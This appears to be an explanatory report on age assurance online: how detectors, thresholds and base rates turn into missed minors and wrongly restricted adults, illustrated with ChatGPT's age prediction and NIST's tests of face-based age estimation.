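# How errors in detecting age and other attributes affect the safety rules that depend on them

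## Safety rules that depend on guessing who the user is

Many online services apply their safety rules to only some users, usually based on age. For example, a pornography site may have to turn away people under 18, and a social network may have to close children's accounts. To find out how old its users are, a service has to ask them, check a record, or guess from whatever it can observe. These methods are together called age assurance. A rule for minors then protects only those whom the service identifies as minors.

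In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a model in ChatGPT that estimates whether an account likely belongs to someone under 18. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the owner gave. If it estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT limits several kinds of content, including "sexual, romantic, or violent role play". A 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT to play her boyfriend should therefore get a refusal or a tamer answer, while a 40-year-old who asks the same should not. An adult whom the model mistakes for a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside identity-checking company.

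### Detector, threshold and rule

Three parts link that 15-year-old's account to the refusal. A detector turns the signals into a score, such as a 70% chance that the owner is under 18. A detector that works from faces usually gives an age in years instead. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, so that an account scoring past a certain value is treated as a teenager's. Finally, a rule acts on the decision, here by restricting romantic roleplay. Any one of these parts can fail while the other two work.

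Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the choice changes how often the software makes each kind of error. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in software that estimates age from a photograph. The report comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests such software continuously and had updated these figures by August 2025. When anyone who looked 25 or older was let in, an algorithm from the British company Yoti let in 6.7% of 17-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 28 cut that to 1.9% with the same algorithm, but increased the share of adults sent for further proof from 9.2% to 15.2%.

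OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for ChatGPT's threshold, but it says the company defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) had already put teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict. In effect, OpenAI has chosen to put more adults into the teen version in order to miss fewer teens. A better detector could miss the same number of teens while misclassifying fewer adults, but someone would still have to decide how to balance the two errors.

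Safety rules can also fail when age detection is not at fault. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a test with more than 4,000 prompts, run before and after OpenAI launched a dedicated teen version in August 2026. The rule against explicit sexual roleplay worked, but no parental alerts arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent. Because those accounts were already linked to a parent, a wrong guess about age is an unlikely explanation. In other cases, the rule is missing altogether. According to *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), online services often can identify the children on their platforms but claim they can't and do nothing.

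*Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) divides the process differently, into four parts: the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision that follows. The first two correspond roughly to the detector's input and the detector itself. This division makes it easier to see that different companies may control different parts, as when Persona judges the selfie and OpenAI decides what the account may do. Of the 85 publications on age assurance for children that the paper reviews, only 25 deal with accuracy, error or fairness, compared with 52 on rights and access. Researchers rarely specify who is responsible when a system wrongly shuts a child out.

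### Where the age comes from

The simplest way to learn a user's age is to have them declare it by typing a birth date or ticking a box, but this is unreliable when a child has a reason to lie. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) leaves this method out of its comparison because declaration enforces nothing. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) concludes that for age limits below 18, a declaration or a parent's consent will often be the most practical option. ChatGPT still asks for a birth date alongside its age prediction model, but OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that the model can move an account into the teen version whatever date its owner gave.

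That model is an example of age inference, also called age prediction, which means guessing a user's age from account data, writing or behaviour. *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how Instagram's software looks at posts about birthdays or school, at who a person's friends are, and at when they log in, since someone who is always offline during school hours is probably in school. Users don't have to provide anything new, and an account's whole history is hard to fake. But a new account gives the software little data, and Lueks and colleagues worry that people will open one short-lived account after another to avoid detection. They also doubt that behaviour can separate a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, as some laws now require.

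Age estimation infers a user's age from a physical trait, nearly always the face. The user needs a camera but no identity documents, which suits young people who have none. Eric Rescorla's *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a post on his blog Educated Guesswork, distinguishes random errors from those that recur each time a person is checked. Hanaoka and colleagues saw random errors when they ran estimators on a one-minute phone video of a team member. His estimated age varied from frame to frame, even while he sat nearly still. Recurring errors happen because some people look older or younger than they are. A second selfie may help with a random error, but not when an adult has a young face.

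Verification means establishing age from a reliable record. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, usually along with their own face to show that the document is theirs, or asks a bank or phone company that already knows their age to confirm it. If the document is genuine and the face matches, the age is right. Lueks and colleagues therefore rate the assurance as high, compared with low to medium for estimating age from faces. The main weakness is that some people have no documents. German law requires an identity document only from the age of 16, and KGI notes that when an age limit is below 18, many minors close to it will have no government ID.

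About 9% of US adults have no valid driving licence, and Rescorla argues that turning them away is as much an error as turning away an adult who looks 17. Counting both as errors, he estimates that, for an audience like Facebook's, face estimation would wrongly reject 6.9% of adults and ID checks would wrongly reject 11.3%. The comparison is rough because the face data came from Yoti, which sells the software, and some people without a licence have a passport. Still, it gives reason to doubt the assumption that ID checks are more accurate than face estimation.

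Researchers use these labels less consistently than this section suggests. Ma and colleagues found "age verification" used for document checks, face estimation and even ages that users had merely stated. NIST uses the term in its own tests for software that analyzes a face and gives a yes-or-no result.

### Sex and race

Systems also guess other attributes, chiefly sex and race, but seldom to trigger a safety rule. Advertisers guess sex to choose which advertisement to show. Giggle, an Australian social app for women, decided whom to admit using software that guessed applicants' sex from a selfie. Like ChatGPT's system, it applied a rule based on whether a detector's score passed a threshold. Race detectors are mostly used to check other systems. US regulators have estimated borrowers' race from surname and address to see whether lenders discriminate, because most lenders are not allowed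 to ask about race for loans other than mortgages.

Checking whether an age estimator fails more often for one group also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and good records are scarce. Hanaoka and colleagues had race labels for their police mugshots but did not use them because the labels were unreliable. They compared groups using immigration photographs instead, with region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity.

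### Two errors and their confusing names

Whatever the source of the age, a yes-or-no decision can treat someone under the limit as old enough (a missed minor), such as a 15-year-old who gets romantic roleplay, or treat someone over the limit as a minor (a wrongly restricted adult). TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported on adults stuck in ChatGPT's teen mode, some of whom resented having to provide more personal details to get out.

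Most publications call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but which is which depends on what the test is meant to find, so readers need to check each time. NIST tests whether people are old enough, so its false positive is a minor who passes as old enough. ACCS's *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, from a British certification body, follows the same convention. A detector built to find minors would more naturally use the opposite one. Lueks and colleagues write that a 17-year-old taken for 20 or for 13 leads to "false negatives or false positives", and if they meant that order, their false negative is NIST's false positive. Rescorla instead writes "false accept" and "false reject".

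The two error rates also have different denominators. The missed-minor rate is the share of all minors tested whom the system lets through, and the other is the share of all adults tested whom it holds up. Under NIST's method, if the legal age is 18 and the threshold is 25, a 20-year-old whom the software correctly judges to be 20 still counts as an error, because the system held up someone legally entitled to enter. Hanaoka and colleagues considered discounting such cases but decided against it, reasoning that the higher threshold exists only because the software is imperfect.

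Judging how far to trust a single decision requires the base rate as well as the two error rates. The base rate is the share of people in the population who have the attribute: if 100 of a site's 1,000 users are minors, the base rate of minors is 10%. Rescorla illustrates its effect with a COVID test that is wrong for 5% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. If 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them are infected, 45 of the 140 positive results will be wrong. This is one reason to distrust a single error rate in a sales brochure. ACCS calls the common practice of quoting only the false positive rate inadequate.

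A detector's scores are well calibrated if, among the accounts it scores as 70% likely to belong to a minor, about 70% do. If the scores are poorly calibrated, a company that sets its threshold at 70% can't tell from the score how likely an account at that threshold is to belong to a minor.

For detectors that give an age in years, the usual measure is mean absolute error, or MAE. Take the gap between estimated and true age for each person, ignore its direction, and average:

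MAE = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

If the software estimates a 17-year-old's age as 20 and a 30-year-old's as 29, the errors are 3 years and 1 year, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 2 years. Only the first error affects a rule that starts at 18, but the MAE doesn't show this. Hanaoka and colleagues say that MAE is the wrong measure for yes-or-no decisions, and their results support this. Two algorithms, one from the German company Cognitec and one from the Czech Technical University, had the same MAE of 2.5 years for people aged 18 to 24 in the same photographs. With the threshold at 25, Cognitec's algorithm let through 1.4% of girls aged 14 to 17, and the university's let through 3.2%.

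### Why declaration stopped being enough

For most of the internet's history, nearly everyone accepted a ticked box as proof of age. An exception was Germany, which has required strict checks for adult content since 2002. Other governments introduced stricter rules in 2025 and 2026. The UK's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use "highly effective" checks, and under the regulator's guidance simple self-declaration does not qualify. Australia barred under-16s from social media in December 2025. Ma and colleagues also cite a Texas law that makes app stores verify age and a Californian law that will make operating systems pass on a user's age bracket by 2027. EU law is less strict. As Lueks and colleagues read it, age checks on platforms are recommended and perhaps politically expected, but not required.

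Lawsuits pushed in the same direction. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled claims by US states that it had harmed children. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the potential cost of this settlement and a separate agreement with Texas at about $18 billion. Ortutay reports that the settlement sets specific targets for Meta's rate of mistaking minors for adults and requires regular outside audits. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) presents OpenAI's launch alongside seven lawsuits filed against the company in 2025 over psychological harm, but the link is weaker than in Meta's case because the timing alone does not show that the suits caused the launch.

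Some of the new rules limit the detector's error rate. Rescorla cites proposed rules from New York's attorney general that would cap the share of minors a system may let through at 15% of 17-year-olds, 8% of 16-year-olds, 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds, and less for younger children. A company whose detector exceeds these caps can build a better detector, or it can move the threshold, which is much quicker but restricts more adults.

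## How a detector's errors become the rule's errors

New York's proposed caps would limit how many minors a company may miss. Without such a cap, the company has to weigh missed minors against wrongly restricted adults itself. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a formula for this kind of choice in any yes-or-no prediction where the two possible errors do unequal harm.

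### Where to put the threshold

Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, C_A the cost of restricting an adult, and C_M the cost of missing a minor. Restricting the account does harm only if the owner is an adult, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_A. Leaving the account alone does harm only if the owner is a minor, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Restricting is therefore the cheaper choice when

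(1 − p) × C_A < p × C_M

which rearranges to

p > C_A / (C_A + C_M)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. An account with a 15% chance of belonging to a minor then goes into the teen version, even though its owner is probably an adult. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

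The right threshold depends only on how bad it is to miss a minor relative to restricting an adult, so anyone who knows a company's threshold can work out the ratio it implies. A threshold of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad. A threshold of 70% implies that missing a minor is less than half as bad as restricting an adult, which would be hard to reconcile with a company's claim that it puts teen safety first.

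The harm an error does can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment. By the same logic, a chatbot could restrict explicit roleplay at a 5% chance that the user is a minor and diet advice only at 25%. ChatGPT doesn't appear to use separate thresholds like these. According to OpenAI's help page, a prediction that someone may be under 18 turns on the whole teen version, so one decision about the account controls rules with quite different stakes.

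The formula also says what to do with a new account that has given the detector nothing to work with. The best available estimate is then the base rate. If 10% of users are minors and missing one is more than nine times as costly as restricting an adult, the service should restrict every new account until it learns more. OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the safer version when information is incomplete fits a high cost ratio, a high share of minors, or both. (A service can also ask for more evidence before deciding, which a later section takes up.)

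### Why the score has to be a real probability

The formula requires a true probability, which a detector's score may not be. Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 accounts a 5% chance of belonging to a minor, when 150 of them actually do. With a 10% threshold, the service restricts none of them. If wrongly restricting an adult does 1 unit of harm and missing a minor does 9, that decision does 1,350 units of harm, while restricting all of them would have done 850.

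A detector can correctly rank accounts by how likely they are to belong to a minor and still get the probabilities wrong. Elkan describes this problem in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every signal as independent evidence and so tend to give scores too close to 0 or 1. A naive Bayes age detector might count homework questions and inactivity during school hours as separate clues, even though both come from the user being in school.

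One remedy is to test many thresholds on accounts whose owners' ages are known, instead of using the formula, and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. Teaching slides from LMU Munich apply this method to a set of German loan applications. The formula gives a threshold of 75%, but for one widely used type of model, the threshold that worked best in practice was substantially different.

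Scores can also go wrong when a detector moves to a new population. Companies often train detectors on a mix that doesn't match their users, such as equal numbers of minors and adults. Elkan proves how to correct for this. In terms of odds (the probability of being a minor divided by the probability of being an adult), the correction is

new odds = old odds × (odds of a minor among the new users) / (odds of a minor in the training data)

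If a detector trained on equal numbers of minors and adults gives an account a score of 50%, the chance that the account belongs to a minor is 10% on a service where 10% of users are minors, and 30% where 30% are. A company that used a 50% cut-off score on both services would be giving very different relative weights to missing a minor and misclassifying an adult, probably without realizing it.

The correction assumes that minors on the new service give off the same signals as minors in the training data, and likewise for adults. This assumption is doubtful if the minors in the training data were mostly 13-year-olds and the new service attracts 17-year-olds, or if minors on the new service are trying to pass as adults.

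### Who decides what each error costs

The formula doesn't determine whether the ratio should be nine, two or a hundred. Ma and colleagues point out that the same finding, such as "over 18", is used in decisions with very different stakes. A wrongful refusal may briefly delay someone at a website or stop a lawful purchase, and a wrongful admission may give a child a personalized feed or a regulated product. In the UK, the Children's Code ties the certainty a service needs to the risks it creates for children, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, holds every service its duties cover to the same "highly effective" standard. Neither specifies a unit for comparing certainty with the harm an error causes.

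US law is no more precise. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Under the Court's test, a law must serve the government's interest without burdening "substantially more speech than is necessary". Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, try to turn this test into something engineers can use. They separate how well a system catches minors from how convenient it is for adults, which falls as the system delays or excludes more of them. But they don't offer a number for "substantially", and they say they aren't trying to replace legal judgment with arithmetic.

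Civil liberties groups put C_A much higher than most child-safety groups do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a US digital rights group, argues that age gates on lawful content violate every user's right to information, often interfere with anonymity and make data less secure. It reads *Paxton* as not approving gates on speech that is legal for both minors and adults. On this view, having to show a face or a document can harm an adult even when the decision is correct, and the formula above leaves that harm out.

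By contrast, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the assessment with more than 4,000 prompts mentioned earlier, calls on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. It comes from Common Sense Media, the parent organization of the Youth AI Safety Institute. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), a summary by a member of the team, says OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before letting people in. Stronger checks would put some of the burden on every adult user.

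Part of this disagreement is about different rules. The Knight-Georgetown Institute distinguishes safer defaults, such as a less personalized feed, from blocking a service entirely. An adult who wrongly gets the safer default loses less than one who is blocked, so the same concern for minors justifies a lower threshold for treating a user as a minor. Minors may also have less reason to evade a default if they can still enjoy the service.

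A better detector would make the dispute matter less. A ratio of 3 to 1 gives a threshold of 25%, and a ratio of 99 to 1 gives 1%. If nearly all adults scored below 1% and nearly all minors above 25%, people using these two thresholds would still agree on how to treat almost every account. They would disagree only about accounts that score between the thresholds, and a weak detector puts many accounts there.

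### What the base rate does to the totals

According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, OpenAI's system mistook roughly 12% of minors for adults, on a service with about 100 million underage users a week. If that rate held across all of them, the system would mistake about 12 million minors for adults.

Suppose a service has one million accounts, 10% of them belonging to minors, and its detector misses 12% of minors and restricts 5% of adults. Only the 12% comes from the report, and the other inputs are invented. The service then restricts 88,000 minors and misses 12,000. It also restricts 45,000 adults, who make up 34% of the 133,000 restricted accounts. The table keeps the two error rates fixed and changes only the share of minors.

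| Share of minors | Minors missed | Minors restricted | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of all restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,400 | 17,600 | 49,000 | 74% |
| 10% | 12,000 | 88,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| 30% | 36,000 | 264,000 | 35,000 | 12% |

The same detector could therefore look imprecise on a business networking site and precise on a gaming platform. A high share of adults can also make a detector look better than it is. In the 10% case, 98.6% of the people in the adult version are adults, but that figure mostly reflects how many adults there were to begin with. A detector that called everyone an adult would score 90% on the same measure.

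Complaints from adults are hard to interpret for a similar reason. TechRadar's report of adults stuck in teen mode shows that the error happens, but even a perfectly calibrated detector with a 10% threshold would lead to such complaints. About nine in ten accounts just above that threshold belong to adults, and the service has accepted those errors in order to catch the one in ten that belongs to a minor.

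### Cascades

Many services use more than one score. In a cascade, a quick first check runs on every account and flags some for a more careful second check. Suppose the first check flags 30% of minors and the second correctly identifies 98% of those flagged minors. The cascade then catches 0.30 × 0.98, or 29.4%, of all minors. A company could truthfully advertise the second check as 98% accurate on the minors it examines, even though the cascade misses about 70% of minors overall.

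Improving the second stage barely helps here. A perfect second stage would raise the total to only 30%, while a first stage that flagged 40% of minors would raise it to 39.2% with the second stage unchanged. The advantage of a cascade is that it restricts fewer adults. If the first stage flags 5% of adults and the second clears nine in ten of those, the service restricts 0.5% of adults, or 4,500 instead of 45,000 in the example above.

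In an age cascade, the second stage can correct a false alarm from the first, but it can't correct a missed minor, because that case never reaches it. *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps* (2019) attempts to measure how errors spread between steps in image classification. It splits error into a direct part and a part that spreads to later steps, and links the two by a factor that it assumes is constant throughout. That assumption fits an age cascade poorly, because only one of the two types of first-stage error can be corrected later.

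The share of errors that start at the first stage varies widely. In the invented cascade above, the first stage accounts for 70 of every 70.6 missed minors. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) tested a real cascade that labels messages in three steps. The cascade got all three labels right for 71.7% of 1,321 messages, and 19.6% of the errors began at the first step. Improving the later steps could not have fixed those errors, but most errors began after the first step. A company therefore has to measure each stage to know which one to improve.

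Multiplying the stages' rates also assumes that the second stage's rate stays the same whichever minors the first stage flags. *Probabilistic Modeling of Progressive Filtering* (2016) shows that a classifier needs separate error rates for use in a pipeline, because earlier stages have already selected the cases it receives. The minors whom a weak first stage flags are probably the obvious ones, such as 13-year-olds who write about their teachers. If the company lowers the first threshold to flag 60% of minors, the extra ones will be harder to recognize. If the second stage catches only 80% of those extra minors, the cascade catches 53.4% of all minors, not the 58.8% expected from the old rate of 98%.

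### Appeals

Letting restricted users appeal adds another stage. Appeals help adults, but some minors will use them too. If one in ten of the minors caught by the cascade above later passes an appeal, the share of minors who stay restricted falls from 29.4% to 26.5%.

Whether appeals reduce total harm depends on who appeals. In the earlier example of a million accounts with a single detector, if 60% of the 45,000 restricted adults appeal and 90% of those succeed, 24,300 adults are freed. If a quarter of the 88,000 restricted minors appeal and 10% of those succeed, 2,200 minors are freed. If leaving a minor unrestricted counts as nine times as harmful as restricting an adult, freeing the adults removes 24,300 units of harm and freeing the minors adds 19,800, so appeals do slightly more good than harm. If half of the restricted minors appealed instead, appeals would do more harm than good on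 this measure. There may still be good reasons to offer them, since the calculation leaves out the value of being able to contest a decision.

Some adults, like some of those in TechRadar's report, are reluctant to send a selfie. This makes the balance worse, because they stay restricted while a determined 17-year-old may be willing to send one.

A successful appeal may also be permanent. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This saves adults from having to prove their age repeatedly. But if a 16-year-old passes the selfie check as an adult, age prediction can't correct the mistake later.

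### Repeated attempts and repeated scoring

So far everyone has had one attempt at each check. If a minor has probability q of passing and can try k times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^k

A minor who fails an age check might try again with a selfie in different light, or open a new account. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of passing at least once is 41% over five attempts and 65% over ten. An error rate measured on single attempts is therefore a poor guide to how many minors will pass a check that allows unlimited attempts.

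*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses the same formula for a student who applies to several colleges and needs only one to accept them. It proves that the system as a whole can be unfair even if every college treats applicants fairly. Small differences in the chance of success can grow with repeated attempts. If one 17-year-old has a 10% chance of fooling a selfie check and another has a 5% chance, the gap between them is 5 percentage points after one attempt and 18 after five. With enough attempts the gap closes again, because both eventually get through.

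Two groups with equal average chances on one attempt can still have unequal chances over several. In another of their examples, both groups have an average 75% chance of acceptance on one application. Everyone in the first group has that chance, while half of the second group is certain to succeed and the other half has a 50% chance. After two applications, 93.75% of the first group has at least one acceptance, compared with 87.5% of the second. Similarly, if a regulator finds that two groups have equal error rates on a single selfie, the rates may still differ once people retry.

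For adults, repeated predictions increase the chance of being wrongly flagged. OpenAI's help page says that predictions can change over time and that a new one can move an account out of the adult version, but it gives no schedule. Suppose a service rescores every account monthly and each rescoring has an independent 1% chance of flagging an adult. Over a year, 11.4% of adults would be flagged at least once. On the imaginary service, that is about 102,000 people, compared with 9,000 in any one month.

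The effect on wrongly flagged adults depends on how easily a flag can be removed. If next month's score can clear it, most of the 102,000 lose a month of full access. If only an appeal can clear it, the number of restricted adults keeps growing. Rescoring also gives the detector more chances to find minors it missed. If the rounds were independent and each had a 30% chance of finding a missed minor, the detector would find 88% of them within six rounds.

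### When the errors are correlated

A minor's repeated attempts to pass an age check are rarely independent, because some 17-year-olds look 25 in every selfie. This matters when a check wrongly passes 10% of minors on a single attempt. If every minor has an independent 10% chance on each attempt, 41% get through within five attempts. If one minor in ten always passes and the rest never do, only 10% get through, however many times they try. Real checks fall between these extremes, depending on how much of the error varies randomly from one attempt to the next.

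The same problem arises when a service combines two detectors. Suppose each misses 12% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults, and the service restricts anyone whom either detector flags. The table shows the result for the million accounts at three levels of correlation between the detectors' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means both detectors always err on the same people.

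| Correlation between errors | Minors missed by both | Adults flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,440 | 87,750 |
| 0.5 | 6,720 | 66,375 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 45,000 |

The top row uses simple multiplication, which assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. Under that assumption, adding the second detector cuts missed minors by 88%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the cut is 44%. The second detector then catches fewer additional minors, but it also restricts fewer additional adults.

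Different age detectors can make errors on the same people because some ages are harder to detect than others. A 17-year-old is difficult to tell from an 18-year-old by face, writing or the times they are active. Detectors trained on similar data may also share mistakes.

The best data on shared mistakes come from language models answering test questions, so they show how strong the effect can be but don't measure it for age detection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong on one benchmark. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models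 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. A majority vote among age checks from several vendors could likewise be less accurate than the best single check.

Errors at different stages of a pipeline can also be linked. *CornViT* (2026), which sorts images of corn kernels in three stages, multiplies the three accuracies to estimate that about 80% of kernels are sorted correctly. It warns that correlated errors would change this estimate and that only a test of the whole pipeline would find the true figure. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) measured such a link in a system that processes peer reviews of research papers. In one part of the system, the final judging step was wrong 31% of the time when the earlier steps had worked properly and 47% of the time when they hadn't. Cases with an earlier fault still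 made up only about 16% of the final errors in that part, because such faults were uncommon.

### One missed minor in distress

If a 15-year-old who signed up to ChatGPT as an adult writes that she wants to hurt herself, she gets a protection reserved for teenagers only if the age detector classifies her as a minor and a second detector flags her distress. If the first works for 88% of minors and the second for 80% of messages like hers (an invented figure), she has a 70% chance of getting the protective response. An alert to her parents also requires a linked parent account. If half of teenagers had one, the chance of an alert would be 35%.

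Even that is probably too generous, because the conditions aren't independent. A teenager who gave a false age to avoid restrictions is unlikely to have asked a parent to link accounts. Her crisis might also make her harder to recognize as a teenager when she most needs the protection, because her activity may look more like an adult's if she stops going to school and starts chatting at all hours.

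Common Sense Media tested both steps. For the first, testers posing as young teenagers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13. Fowler quotes one reply in which the chatbot used the stated age: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

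This test is too small to estimate how often OpenAI's system misses minors. The accounts were new, and it may need more than a week to identify a minor. But a real 13-year-old could also open a new account, and a week is a long time for a child in crisis to go without protection.

For the second step, the testers used accounts registered to 13-year-olds, so age detection could not be the problem. Child psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. After the launch of the teen version, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT offered one in 74% of its replies and named a crisis hotline in 23%. Parental alerts were rarer. One linked account produced two alerts over 450 prompts, of which 251 called for a crisis resource. The newly linked accounts mentioned earlier produced no alerts, but this evidence is weaker because OpenAI later said that accounts must be linked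 for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts hadn't been.

A rule that needs two detectors to work can also widen differences between groups. If each detector works 90% of the time for one group of teenagers and 80% for another, and the detectors fail independently, the protection reaches 81% of the first group and 64% of the second. The 10-point gap in each detector becomes a 17-point gap in the result. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately is not enough to show whether a system is fair.

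A company can avoid some of these errors by not making a protection depend on age. If ChatGPT gives a crisis hotline number to anyone who seems suicidal, the age detector's mistakes don't affect that rule. Parental alerts and a ban on romantic roleplay for minors still have to depend on age.

Failures after detection also change where the age threshold should be. In Elkan's full formula, C_M is the difference between the harm to a minor the system misses and the harm to one it catches. If the teen version prevents only half the harm it is supposed to, C_M falls by half. A ratio of nine to one becomes 4.5 to one, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. A company that kept it at 10% would be restricting many adults for too little benefit to minors.

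## Laboratory tests of age estimation from faces

The worked examples so far have mostly used invented error rates, but NIST has measured real ones for software that estimates age from a face. It resumed testing in 2023, nine years after its previous report, and now runs developers' submitted algorithms on about 11.5 million photographs of people whose ages it knows.

### From a photograph to an age

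An age estimator finds the face in a picture and passes the pixels to a neural network. During training, the network estimated the age of each person in a large set of photographs, and the training procedure adjusted it to reduce the difference between its estimates and the people's true ages. Nobody programmed it to look for creases or jowls, and Hanaoka and colleagues say it is unclear whether such networks detect signs of age that people miss.

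Some networks output an age directly. Others assign a probability to every possible age and report the weighted average, so a person judged equally likely to be 16 or 20 is reported as 18. A service that receives only that number can't tell how uncertain the estimate was.

Face recognition compares two photographs to judge whether they show the same person, while an age estimator needs only one, which the service can then delete. Recognition software has become very good at ignoring lighting and facial expression because a person's identity stays fixed, whereas age changes and people of the same age show it to different degrees. Hanaoka and colleagues doubt that age estimators need to become as good at ignoring lighting and expression, as long as their errors stay within some bound.

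### How the test works

Developers send NIST compiled software, which NIST runs on its own machines without seeing how it works. The photographs stay with NIST, so developers cannot train on them. Each developer may submit a new algorithm every four months. The August 2025 edition covered 33 algorithms from 20 developers and used four collections of photographs.

| Collection | Photographs | Source | Main use |
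|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consulates in Mexico | Comparison with 2014, children |
| Border | 2.7 million | Webcams at US border crossings | Effect of poor photographs |
| Mugshots | 1.5 million | US police, after arrests | Accuracy on standard photographs |
| Application | 1.1 million | Interviews at US immigration offices | Age thresholds, region of birth |

Most figures below come from the application photographs, which have plain backgrounds and good lighting and show nobody wearing glasses. Each figure for a single year of age is an average over both sexes and six regions of birth, which hides the large differences between groups described in the next section.

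Age estimation software has improved since 2014. On the same visa photographs, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years to 2.6. The improvement was uneven, though, because no new algorithm estimated age more accurately than the best 2014 algorithm on more than about two-thirds of the photographs.

### Why a small average error can still miss many minors

Suppose one estimator overestimates everyone's age by exactly 3 years. Another is right for 70% of people and 10 years too high for the other 30%. Both have an MAE of 3 years. If a service admits anyone estimated to be 25 or older, the first estimator passes no 17-year-olds and the second passes 30% of them.

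A constant error raises an estimator's MAE, even though a service could cancel that error by moving its threshold. *FATE*, a slide presentation on the tests (Hanaoka, 2025), adds that errors can be asymmetric, so two algorithms with the same MAE may err mostly in opposite directions.

This can reverse the ranking of two algorithms. Among girls aged 14 to 17, the newest algorithm from Yoti in the August 2025 edition had an MAE of 3.1 years, and the newest from the Lithuanian company Nominder had an MAE of 3.9. With the threshold at 25, Yoti's algorithm passed 5.6% of the girls and Nominder's passed 2.1%. A company that chose the one with the lower MAE would wrongly pass more than twice as many girls.

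### Challenge-T

The threshold of 25 in these examples comes from a policy that NIST calls Challenge-T. The service accepts anyone estimated to be at least T years old and asks everyone else for further proof of age. T is higher than the legal limit to allow for the software's errors. For a limit of 18, T is usually 25.

For people of age i, two rates describe the result:

FPR_i(T) = share of people aged i whom the software estimates at T or older, for i below L

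FNR_i(T) = share of people aged i whom the software estimates below T, for i at or above L

The first is the missed-minor rate at that age. The second is the share of adults of that age who must supply further proof.

A regulator can infer little from a "Challenge-25" rule about how many minors will get through, because algorithms differ widely in accuracy. With the threshold at 25, the best algorithm in the August 2025 edition, from the French company Idemia, passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds, and the worst passed 52.2%. To pass no more than 1% of 17-year-olds, a service would have needed a threshold of 26 with Idemia's algorithm, 30 with Yoti's newest and 36 with the worst. A rule that caps the share of minors who get through, as New York has proposed, therefore constrains a company much more than a rule that only sets a threshold.

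### Weighing missed minors against delayed adults

To compare thresholds, NIST combines the rates for single ages into two averages. It calls the one for minors ineffectiveness:

Ineffectiveness(T) = Σ w_i × p_i × FPR_i(T) / Σ w_i × p_i, for all ages i from 0 to L − 1

Here w_i is the share of the population aged i, and p_i is the probability that someone of that age would try to get past the check. If nearly all attempts come from 17-year-olds, the result is close to the missed-minor rate for 17-year-olds. The average for adults is called inconvenience and has the same form:

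Inconvenience(T) = Σ w_i × p_i × FNR_i(T) / Σ w_i × p_i, for all ages i from L to the oldest in the population

Here p_i is the probability that an adult of age i would use the service. NIST gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight.

The table uses regula-000 from Regula Forensics, one of the strongest algorithms, as an example for a legal limit of 18. The last column gives a calculation of how many adults a perfect estimator would send for further proof.

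| Threshold | Ineffectiveness | Inconvenience | Inconvenience of a perfect estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |

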